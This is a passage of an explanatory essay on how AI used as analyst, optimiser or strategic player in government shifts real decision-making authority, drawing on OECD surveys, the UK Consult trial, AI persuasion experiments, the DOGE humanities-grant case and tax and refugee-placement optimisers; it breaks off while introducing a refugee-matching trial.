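# How AI could change who makes public decisions: AI as analyst, optimiser and strategic player in government

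## What a public decision consists of and where AI enters it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, forecast demand, flag suspicious contracts and answer citizens' questions, and a few have begun to let it complete transactions without a clerk. Most discussion of these uses concerns accuracy, fairness and cost, but they can also change who decides. If a minister signs whatever a model recommends, or a model in the capital replaces the judgement of a district office, power has shifted, whether or not the decisions improve. Some go further and argue that AI will mean public decisions are no longer tied to any particular place, and that outcomes affecting the whole world may come to depend on many AI systems that nobody directs as a whole.

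Testing such claims requires a fairly exact definition of a decision. A public decision is a choice that someone makes in the name of a public authority and that binds or affects people. Examples include issuing a parking fine, setting a tax rate and closing a school. Most public decisions involve more than one act.

### The stages of a decision

Take an invented but ordinary case. A regional health authority has money for one new clinic and must settle where to build it.

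A public decision begins when somebody puts a question on the agenda. Residents of an estate at the edge of town complain that the nearest doctor is an hour away by bus, a councillor takes up the complaint, and a minister finds the money for a clinic. Ministers and legislatures control this stage because they control budgets and parliamentary time. Civil servants then gather evidence such as population figures, timetables and waiting lists. The local health office supplies much of it, along with facts that no database holds, such as which road floods every winter. Civil servants usually draw up the options too, and might cut forty possible plots down to three. The minister or the authority's board chooses one, and the local office buys the land, hires the nurses and sets the opening hours. Afterwards, auditors check the spending and a legislative committee reviews the results. If somebody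 sues, a court decides whether the authority followed the law, but seldom considers whether another plot would have been better.

In practice, these stages don't always happen in order. Evidence often arrives after a minister has half-promised a site, and a bad review puts the matter back on the agenda. But the stages still distinguish the people who influence the outcome, and AI can enter at any of them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, describes uses throughout the cycle in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*. These include spotting emerging problems in large datasets at the start, estimating a policy's effects while officials formulate it, and monitoring the results afterwards.

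There are examples of AI at most stages of a public decision, and in the five described here a person still makes the formal choice. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* describes Polis, an open-source platform that groups the opinions of many citizens and identifies statements they agree on. Germany's Federal Statistical Office is exploring software that finds the costly passages in legal texts and predicts what compliance will cost. Helsinki used a tool called UrbanistAI to visualise alternative street layouts, Belgian road authorities use forecasts of slippery conditions to plan de-icing, and Portugal's Court of Audit is introducing AI to rank procurement cases for its auditors.

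### Authority and discretion

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. In the clinic case the minister has it, as the signature on the approval proves. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever signs. The same person often has both, but a signatory who lacks the time or knowledge to do more than accept what is submitted has only formal authority.

Suppose the minister has ten minutes to consider the clinic, with a file containing three sites, a table of travel times and a recommendation. The minister can reject all three sites, but the official who ruled out the other thirty-seven has probably done more to determine where the clinic is built. Economists have a formal model of this split between the power to decide and influence over the decision. If software now prepares the shortlist, some of that official's authority may pass to whoever built or configured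 the software.

Discretion is the room a rule leaves to the official who applies it. If a health act requires "reasonable access" to a doctor, the planner has to judge whether an hour by bus is reasonable. If the act instead requires that nine in ten residents live within thirty minutes of a clinic by public transport, the planner has very little left to judge beyond whether to use the weekday or the Sunday timetable. Discretion is easy to confuse with real authority. The planner who drew up the shortlist may have settled where the clinic would go despite having no legal room to choose the site.

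### Analyst, optimiser and strategic player

The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This definition covers both a spam filter and a system that awards benefits, so it is little help in working out who decides. Sorting systems by what people give them and what they get back is more useful.

An analyst is AI that selects, summarises or forecasts and leaves the choice to someone else. For the clinic, planners give it ten years of appointment records, census projections and bus timetables. It might forecast 14,000 visits a year from the estate by 2035 and 9,000 from the old town, but it does not name a site.

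An optimiser is AI that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective within stated limits. It needs the analyst's data and one thing more, an objective function, which is the formula that scores options and so fixes what counts as better. For clinics a natural candidate is total travel time. Let pᵢ be the number of people in neighbourhood i, and tᵢ(s) the time each of them needs to reach site s. The optimiser then looks for the site that makes

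Σᵢ pᵢ · tᵢ(s)

as small as possible, among the sites whose cost does not exceed the budget. It returns a site, perhaps the plot behind the bus depot, or a ranking of sites. Nothing in the formula reacts to the search: the neighbourhoods stay where they are while the software compares plots.

The owner of the plot does react. A strategic player is AI that chooses its actions based on how it expects others to respond. Suppose the authority would pay up to €2 million before turning to its second choice, and the owner would sell for anything above €1.4 million, but neither knows the other's figure. An opening offer of €1.5 million might close the deal, or the owner might infer from it that the buyer is a public body with a deadline and hold out for more. An owner who has noticed that the authority always raises its bid in the third round will wait until then. Here the planners supply a goal,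 a spending limit and permission to make offers, and the system returns moves such as an offer, a refusal or a threat to build elsewhere. Whether a move is good depends on the owner's reasoning, including the owner's guesses about the system.

Governments have more experience with AI as analyst and optimiser than as strategic player. The OECD's list of eight tasks that AI performs for government, adapted from a 2022 classification, includes forecasting and "goal-driven optimisation" but not bargaining. Because the classification dates from 2022, the list is weak evidence about present practice, but it shows what officials had in mind when they bought the systems now in use.

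One product can fill all three roles. A planning department might use the same general-purpose language model to summarise consultation responses, to rank sites, and to write to the landowner and answer the replies. The role depends on how people use the output, so the same output from the same code can play different roles. A ranking of plots is analysis if it appears in the annex to a paper, next to two rival rankings and a letter from the local doctors. If the same ranking feeds a purchasing system that opens negotiations for whichever plot comes first, it determines which site is chosen.

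In *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025) classify government AI in a related way, by how much agency people keep. Governance "through" algorithms includes tax software that applies fixed rules under supervision. In governance "with" algorithms, people use the output in their own deliberations, as when planners weigh a model's projections. Their example of governance "by" algorithms is predictive policing software that decides where patrols go. The same software can change category depending on how people use it. If a commander began to redraw the patrol map each morning, the policing system would move from "by" to "with" without any change to its code.

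This limits what anyone can learn from a list of government AI systems. The Dutch public register describes over 1,300 algorithms, with details such as each one's purpose and a point of contact, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). An algorithm's stated purpose does not show how often officials in the office that uses it depart from its output.

### AI services, agentic AI and two meanings of "global"

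An AI service is an AI system that a supplier offers for a bounded task, often to many customers at once. The clinic's demand forecast might come from a company that sells the same forecast to thirty other health authorities. Governments already depend on such shared products. The OECD lists Microsoft Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat among the commercial tools they use, along with models such as Meta's Llama that administrations can run on their own machines.

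Agentic AI is AI that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior about an OECD study of September 2026, contrasts a chatbot, which can explain how to update a database, with an agent, which can update it if it has access and permission. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the term more narrowly, for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over a longer period, and calls a single system that perceives and acts with some autonomy an "AI agent". Who decides depends less on the number of agents than on the role of the human being. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published on 25 September 2026, a working group of government officials describes a person who sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer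 directs each step.

Some AI systems both take actions and reason about an opponent, which makes them agentic and also strategic players. Other systems do only one of these. For example, an agent that renews a thousand expiring licences has no opponent, while a system that advises a human negotiator on the next offer reasons about an opponent but leaves the action to the human.

The first live government services that use AI agents handle routine business at the stage where decisions are carried out. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a trade-press report on a World Bank webinar of November 2026, describes an Abu Dhabi service that renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and a Ukrainian one that lets citizens request income certificates in a chat window. Singapore has tested an agent that guides applicants through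 a social assistance form, but so far only in a mock application. According to the World Bank's specialist, national ID systems are good at confirming the identity of the person who approves an action, but a way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority remains "to be built".

The word "global" is confusing in this subject because it has two unrelated senses. Mathematicians call a solution global when it is the best for all parts of a problem taken together. A plainer name for the search for such a solution is whole-system optimisation, which means choosing for all parts of a system together instead of each part separately. Suppose an authority has money for three clinics. If three officials each look for the best single site, all three may pick the crowded centre, but an official who places the three together will spread them out. The other sense of "global" is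 geographical, and "worldwide" covers it. Something can be global in one sense without being global in the other. Software that times every traffic light in one small town optimises a whole system but affects only that town. If forty health ministries bought the same forecasting service, its errors would have worldwide reach even though nobody had planned anything for the forty countries as a group.

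### How much of this governments do

The best comparative figures come from the OECD's survey of digital government in its member countries. The OECD published the latest round in 2026 and labels it 2025, but the answers cover practice from January 2023 to December 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part.

| Activity | Countries using AI, 2023 round | Countries using AI, 2025 round |
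|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | no figure | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The first two rows belong mostly to the carrying-out stage. Policymaking covers the agenda, the evidence and the options, and oversight corresponds to review. So AI is commonly used to carry out decisions, but much less often to form them. The small rise in policymaking may not be a real increase, since it amounts to two more countries in a pool that grew by three. The figures also record only whether a country uses AI for an activity, not how many decisions it affects.

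The policymaking row may understate the analyst's role. In the same research, 15 of the 36 countries told the OECD that they use generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decision-making, compared with 13 that reported any use of AI in policymaking. Some of those summaries surely concern routine casework, but others may reach policymakers who would not describe a summary as AI support for policymaking.

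It is harder to establish how much of this is routine and how much is trial. The OECD's (2025) review of 200 government use cases found that many initiatives remain in their pilot phase. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* draws on two larger collections. Of nearly 1,500 cases in a European Commission database, 58% were planned, in development or in pilot, whereas 70% of cases in a database for Latin America and the Caribbean were already in operation. The difference probably reflects collection methods. Researchers built the Latin American database from public information, which tends to leave out plans and trials, while the European one relies largely on what governments submit.

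Another bias probably leads the databases to understate routine use of AI, although that use would consist largely of old technology. Officials told the OECD that older and narrower systems, perhaps especially in tax administration, have become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them as AI. The OECD also found that most of the working systems among its 200 cases had never spread beyond the office or process where they started.

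The OECD's findings by government function fit the survey. It found AI widely used in public services and in police and disaster work, but mostly in isolated pilots in policy evaluation, public finance and the design of regulation. It warns that its 200 cases are not a representative sample. Review does have one system at full scale, Brazil's Alice, which scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error. According to the OECD, in 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth about €4.15 billion. Alice is an analyst by the definition above, because auditors reach the findings, but it also has considerable influence over which contracts they examine.

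Governments often cannot tell which trials deserve to become routine. Only 10 of the 36 countries told the OECD they had measured the impact of any AI use case, financial or otherwise, while half said they adopt AI based on evidence of potential efficiency or savings. The OECD questions how robust that evidence is and links the lack of measurement to a growing number of pilots that have little potential to expand.

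## AI as analyst: how advice can settle a decision

Officials cannot read everything that bears on a decision, so they depend on others to select and frame the evidence. A minister with ten minutes for a file, for example, relies on whoever prepared it. This selection and framing narrows the choice. The argument is that if AI does this work, it gains real authority over the outcome, although no law has given it any.

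The premise about reading is hard to dispute. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), a test of software that sorts consultation responses, reports that the UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year and that some attract more than 100,000 responses. At a minute each, one person would need about 1,670 hours to read 100,000 responses, roughly a working year.

Whether selecting the options narrows the choice depends on what else the decider knows. Given a shortlist of three clinic sites, a minister who grew up in the town can ask why the plot behind the bus depot was left out, while one who has never been there will probably pick one of the three. The effect of framing also depends on what the decider knows. A planner can report that nine in ten residents live within thirty minutes of a site, or that 4,000 residents do not, and only a reader who knows that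 the town has 40,000 people will see that these are the same fact.

The OECD's survey showed that governments have begun to hand work over to AI. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that AI thereby gains authority. Somebody chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided how long the summary should be. If that person understands how these choices affect the result, they hold the authority. People lose it only to the extent that the software selects in ways nobody chose or noticed.

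### A model of who prevails

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) modelled a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who can only recommend one, like an official and an adviser in government. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one is so harmful that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. The official learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the adviser does so independently with probability e. An informed official picks the project they like best. An uninformed official follows the adviser's recommendation, if there is one. The adviser's recommendation therefore decides the outcome with probability (1−E)e.

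| Outcome | Probability | E = 0.6, e = 0.5 | E = 0.3, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official is informed and chooses | E | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Only the adviser is informed, and the official follows | (1−E)e | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | (1−E)(1−e) | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The official has the same legal powers in both columns, yet the adviser's share of the outcomes more than triples. A better adviser alone would raise that share only from 0.20 to 0.36, and a less informed official alone would raise it to 0.35. The large shift requires both changes, and the model gives a reason to expect them together. The adviser's favourite project is worth a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of what the official's own favourite is worth to the official. Becoming informed is then worth 1−αe to the official. With α at 0.8, that gain falls from 0.60 to 0.28 as e rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so an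 official with a better adviser has less reason to study the file.

The calculation assumes that an uninformed official follows the advice. In the model this is sensible, because the adviser's favourite project is worth something to the official and a blind choice could be disastrous. The official may still be worse off in the second case than in the first. Ignoring the effort saved, the official's expected benefit is E + (1−E)eα, which is 0.6 + 0.2α in the first case and 0.3 + 0.63α in the second. The second is higher only if α, the match between their aims, exceeds about 0.70. Below that level, the second case still has more decisions based on someone's knowledge, but the official gets less of what they wanted.

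An AI analyst differs from Aghion and Tirole's subordinate in two ways. First, it need not have interests of its own, so α here measures how well the criteria people built into it, deliberately or not, match the official's aims. Second, an uninformed subordinate in their model makes no recommendation, but a language model will usually make one whether or not it has a sound basis. The official may be unable to tell sound recommendations from unfounded ones, and automation bias makes this more likely. In that case, the official in the second column, who is uninformed in 70% of cases, follows the AI in all of them, including the tenth of them in which the AI is uninformed too.

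### How a consultation becomes a list of themes

In a public consultation, people can see how an AI analyst selects evidence by comparing its summary with the original responses, which are kept. Traditionally, staff read some of the responses, list the common themes, and then tag every response with the themes it raises. The final report gives the number of responses tagged with each theme. A language model can take over most of this. The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult, which generates candidate themes from the responses, condenses them into a shorter list, and assigns each response to one or more themes on that list.

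Views can disappear at each step. When staff draw the themes from a sample, a point that only thirty people make may never become a theme. Consult reduces this risk by generating themes from all the responses, but it cannot include the views of people who never responded. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025), a review of AI across the policy cycle, warns that AI tools may give too much weight to digitally skilled groups.

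Grouping responses into themes can also lose information. In a live trial with the Scottish Government, officials split a theme covering all protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, because the combined theme would not have shown whether a concern was about disability or age. The engineers used Consult to keep theme names neutral, which guards against slant but also hides how strongly people felt. Some reviewers tagged responses as "Other" because they had no way to record that a response was negative.

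The trial used a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six expert reviewers divided the responses among themselves, looked at the themes Consult had assigned and corrected them. Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) with recall R (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found):

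F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If Consult tags a response with theme A and the reviewer decides on A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. F1 averaged 0.76 across all responses, and reviewers left Consult's tags unchanged on 60% of them. When two people reviewed the same responses in an earlier test, the F1 score between them was 0.81 and they chose identical themes 62% of the time. By these figures, Consult agrees with a human reviewer nearly as closely as another human does.

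The agreement is probably somewhat inflated, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. A reviewer who left a tag unchanged might have chosen the same one independently, or might only have found it acceptable. The Incubator for AI was also evaluating its own product. A later UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult on a call for views by the Independent Water Commission, against 0.74 between human reviewers. Consult may be more consistent than people, but if those reviewers also started from its tags, that alone could explain why they agreed with it more than with each other.

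A more serious weakness was that Consult seldom identified responses that fit no theme on the list. It used the "Other" label 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they replaced the label "No Reason Given". Without the check, people who had given a reason would have been counted as giving none. The reviewers later concluded that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer list before somebody shortened it, and that they should have changed the original themes less.

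Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers need the ranking of themes more than the exact counts, and that the corrections barely affected the ranking. Themes moved by about one place on average, but in the question they chose as an illustration, the top two swapped. Consult had put one ahead by 318 tags to 277, and after correction the other led by 329 to 250. On two other questions a theme moved five places. A minister who asks only for the main concern could therefore get a different answer depending on whether the tags had been corrected, though an official who reads the full table would lose little without the corrections.

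In this trial, people checked every response, taking a median of 23 seconds. They said they would rather check only a share in future, though they were uneasy about relying on the output with no human check. Checking fewer responses would save the most time on the largest consultations, where officials are also least able to read the responses themselves. In the model's terms, E would fall just as the adviser becomes more useful.

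### Forecasts, and what accuracy means

A summary of a consultation can be checked only against other people's readings of the responses. Forecasts are easier to test because they can be compared with what happens. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and averaging them over many questions helps separate skill from luck.

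*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) reviewed early comparisons between language models and people on questions about politics, economics and science. Models trained on past human forecasts approached the accuracy of human forecasters but did not surpass it, while the combined forecasts of several models sometimes matched those of the best humans. In one experiment, people who used a language model as an assistant became 23% more accurate. The paper also cites work with more cautious results. This evidence predates several generations of models, so it is a poor guide to whether people or machines forecast better now. The result about assistants may be the most relevant to government, where an official usually receives a forecast as one input among others.

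Forecasts used in public decisions are also hard to score. Nobody can check a prediction of 14,000 clinic visits in 2035 until that year, and Pérez-Ortiz warns that forecasts can become self-fulfilling. If the health authority builds on the estate because a model forecast high demand there, the new clinic will attract patients, and no one will learn how many would have come to a clinic in the old town. A model's good record on questions about elections or inflation does not remove this problem. Pérez-Ortiz recommends that governments explore a range of possible futures instead of a single prediction, which would also leave a minister more options to choose between.

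### Why persuasiveness needs its own test

The accuracy of advice does not determine whether it changes a decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI's ability to change minds. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a person. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked for about 15 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

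| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and stood to win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after two practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages as short as a debater's, and as slowly. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for talking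 with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The researchers attribute the advantage to the number of claims the AI made. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These results do not prove that extra claims cause persuasion, because the percentages describe group averages and the slowdown changed length and speed together. Participants were also poor judges of truth. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

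An evaluator therefore needs to check the claims in AI advice against evidence and, separately, measure how much an official's decision changes when the official receives it. Measuring accuracy alone would not show how much a system influences its readers, and asking officials whether they found a briefing convincing would reveal almost nothing about whether it was correct. Measuring this influence would be most useful with deliberately flawed advice as well as sound advice.

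Persuasion also weakens the Aghion–Tirole model's assumption that an informed official ignores the adviser. AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). If AI can also change the minds of informed officials, its influence is greater than (1−E)e.

These results may not carry over to government. The participants were paid members of the public, with no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake. The AI had instructions to persuade, which a tool for summarising documents normally does not. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less, however, when a minister reads a paper and approves it the same day.

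### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million that Congress had approved. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had used ChatGPT to pick the grants. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and their lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of what officials asked ChatGPT and how they used the answers.

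The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* describes the procedure, drawing on depositions by two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. They asked ChatGPT "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. They did not define DEI for the model. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*, citing the court's decision, reports that they also acknowledged they had not examined the grant applications.

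Some of ChatGPT's answers were odd. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) mentions a whaling museum's proposal that ChatGPT flagged because it promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that DOGE also cut a grant for heating and air-conditioning after ChatGPT flagged it.

The termination letters carried the signature of the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but DOGE had put it there. In May 2026 a federal district judge, Colleen McMahon, found that DOGE, not McDonald, had ended the grants, that it had no legal authority to do so, and that the cuts violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters, but not to pay the money at once. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any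 viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). In a passage Ascher quotes, she pointed out that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

Accounts differ on how much the answers determined the decisions. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted them wholesale, while CBS News describes ChatGPT as helping to supply rationales. The Spokesman-Review reports that the two men were also looking for grants that they believed added to the national debt. The government maintained that the output was only "context" for its decisions.

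The case counts against the simplest version of the argument about AI advice, because real authority passed from the person who held it by law to two staff members, who could have asked a different question or read the applications. Their broad, undefined question made many positive answers likely. The ruling settles who was responsible for the cuts, but not quite what determined each one. Probably no one at DOGE had decided in advance that air-conditioning should count as DEI. People set the criterion, but ChatGPT's reading of a short description could decide whether a particular museum kept its money. In the model's terms, the officials and their adviser were both almost uninformed, yet the officials followed its advice.

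### Analysis for people who never had any

Ministers and large agencies already have analysts, but many others who take part in public decisions do not, and AI could shift authority towards them. For example, a councillor in a small town may receive only one report on the clinic, written by the officials who favour the site it recommends. If the councillor's chance of being independently informed is 0.1 and the officials' is 0.9, the officials' view prevails with probability 0.81. Suppose a cheap language model raises the councillor's chance to 0.5 by helping to check the travel times and find the sites the report left out. The probability that the officials' view prevails then falls to 0.45, and real authority returns to the councillor, whom voters can remove.

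The tools for this exist. Ascher criticises DOGE but thinks language models may suit tasks such as reviewing research, setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in draft regulations. He is writing about government agencies, but legislators who scrutinise those agencies need the same help. Consult's code is open source, so a council could in principle run it. The Scottish trial suggests this would take some effort. Officials needed several demanding rounds with the engineers to settle the themes, and the evaluators doubted that the process would scale.

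The evidence that AI strengthens weaker participants is so far indirect. Medaglia describes Decide Madrid, a platform where residents propose policies to the city council. Researchers used AI to group and summarise the proposals. He also cites experiments with more than 5,000 people in which an AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", drafted statements of common ground on controversial topics. It did better than human mediators and still included the minority's criticisms. These examples show that AI can help citizens see what they think as a group, but not that any authority decided differently as a result.

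Hackenburg and colleagues see a similar opportunity for small charities and grassroots campaigns, which could compete with richer rivals if persuasive AI became cheap. But they note that equal access would not necessarily mean equal power, because the companies that build the systems could still favour one side by choosing which positions their models can argue.

The councillor's check is useful only if it is independent. If the officials wrote their report with the same AI model that the councillor uses to check it, both may miss the same flooded road, and this problem grows when many governments share one supplier. Checking also takes time, and a part-time councillor has less of it than a ministry. Citizens outside the council have a further difficulty. In the theoretical model, an informed person has influence only if they can choose or recommend. A residents' group may produce an excellent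 analysis of the three clinic sites, but it has no vote on the health authority's board, so its work won't affect the decision unless a board member reads it.

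## AI as optimiser: choosing the objective is the political choice

An AI analyst leaves officials to choose between clinic sites, but an AI optimiser picks the site itself, using a formula someone wrote in advance. Whoever wrote that formula may have settled questions the minister would otherwise have faced, such as how much inconvenience to a village is acceptable to benefit a town.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

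An optimisation problem has four parts: the options, the constraints that exclude some of them (such as a budget), the objective function that scores the rest, and the search for the best score. For three plots, the search takes a few lines of arithmetic. But if each of 125 schools could open at any of three times, there would be more than 10⁵⁹ possible timetables, and the software would have to find a good one without checking them all. AI can improve the search and the predictions that go into the scores, but it cannot establish which outcomes should score highly.

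Suppose a clinic will serve 900 people in a town and 100 in a village, and two sites are within budget.

| Site | Minutes from town | Minutes from village | Average per person | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60 | 10.5 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 16.5 | 30 |

A wins if the objective is the lowest average journey time, and B wins if it is the shortest worst journey. A third objective is the lowest total of everyone's minutes, with each villager's minute counted w times. A then scores 4,500 + 6,000w and B scores 13,500 + 3,000w, so B wins when w is greater than 3.

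Travel data cannot show whether w should be 2 or 4. Facts about the villagers are relevant, such as that many are old or that the last bus leaves at five, but somebody still has to decide how much those facts should count. Setting w at 1 is also a decision, although people can easily make it without noticing.

A constraint that looks like a technical limit can determine the site, just as a weight can. Suppose a site C is 11 minutes from the town and 46 from the village, with an average of 14.5. No value of w makes C the winner, because either A or B always scores better. But if the planners drop the weight, minimise the average and add a rule that nobody may travel for more than 50 minutes, the rule excludes A, and C beats B.

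### Taxing a simulated economy

The best-known attempt to optimise a whole policy with AI set income tax rates in a simulated economy. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), software agents with different levels of skill gather wood and stone, trade, and earn coins by building houses. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximise its own utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with effort. A planner, which learns the same way, sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares out the revenue equally. Because agents change their behaviour whenever the rates change, the researchers trained them on random taxes before letting the planner start optimising.

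Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, the standard theoretical answer to the same problem. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give it as

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

Here T′(z) is the tax rate on an extra unit of income at income level z. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's income responds to the tax rate, and a describes how quickly high incomes thin out. Economists can estimate both. G, the weight society gives to extra money for people with incomes above z, is a value judgement. With a at 1.5 and e at 0.5, the tax rate is 40% if G is 0.5 and 57% if G is 0.

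In a simple economy where each person makes a single decision, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula. In the more complex economy with four agents, it beat the formula on both objectives the researchers tried, by 8% on average utility with extra weight for low earners and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The formula assumes that one person's response to tax does not affect anyone else, but in the simulation a higher tax on the best builder reduced demand for wood and stone, which lowered the income of the poorer agents who sold them.

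The choice of objective changed how the tax schedules ranked. A simplified version of the US federal schedule always scored below the Saez formula on weighted utility, but often above it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI planner's ranking depends on the choice of welfare function. Multiplying equality by productivity treats a 1% loss of one as roughly balanced by a 1% gain in the other. This is a specific political position that few voters would recognise in the formula.

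Simulated taxpayers are also a poor substitute for real ones. An earlier paper from the same project, *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020), reported that, in simulation, AI tax policy improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the baseline policies. In tests with people recruited online, an AI tax policy only achieved a trade-off similar to that of the Saez formula, although it scored higher on welfare weighted towards low earners. The paper said its results were not ready for use as real policy.

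Later projects replaced the agents with language models. Karten and colleagues simulated 100 workers with incomes and personas based on US census data, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. A language model acting as planner proposed tax schedules and saw the resulting welfare scores. In the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but in the results section it scores 10–35% below the Saez benchmark. In the version with seven tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, and a search for a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. That search appears to have started from the planner's own solution, so the comparison shows that the planner's schedule could be improved, but not which method would do better from scratch.

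The 93% is also hard to interpret, because the welfare score includes a penalty for workers who dislike their taxes. The researchers set the penalty so that an error of one tax bracket would halve a worker's utility. Part of the gain therefore comes from satisfying opinions that a language model expressed while role-playing workers. Another language-model planner, *TaxAgent* (2025), reportedly made its simulated society more equal "without substantially compromising productivity", but someone still has to decide how much loss is substantial. Better models may make such simulations more realistic, but they will not determine the value of G.

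### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

Switzerland has tested an optimiser in real refugee placements. Its State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) normally assigns each refugee to one of 26 cantons at random, within quotas. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed using past records to place refugees where they would be more likely to find work.

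Their method first uses a separate model for each location to predict a newcomer's chance of employment there from characteristics such as age, country of origin and language. Because families move together, a formula then combines their members' predictions into one score for each location. Finally, matching software assigns all the families to maximise the average score without exceeding any location's capacity. Because the software optimises across all families, a family may get its second-best location if another family would gain more from the best one.

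The middle step contains an easily missed choice about how to combine family members' chances of finding work into one score. The 2018 paper preferred the chance that at least one member would find work, but SEM later asked for the average chance per adult. Take a couple whose individual chances are 60% and 10% in one canton, and 40% and 35% in another. If their chances are independent, at least one of them finds work with probability 64% in the first canton and 61% in the second. But the average chance is 35% in the first and 37.5% in the second. The two formulas therefore send the couple to different cantons, and the choice between them depends on whether the state cares more about having one earner in each household or about work for each adult.

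The researchers applied the method to past arrivals and estimated that it would have raised employment from 34% to 48% in the United States and from 15% to 26% in Switzerland. These estimates are hypothetical because the refugees had already gone elsewhere. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) have since run what they believe is the first randomised trial of the method, reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*.

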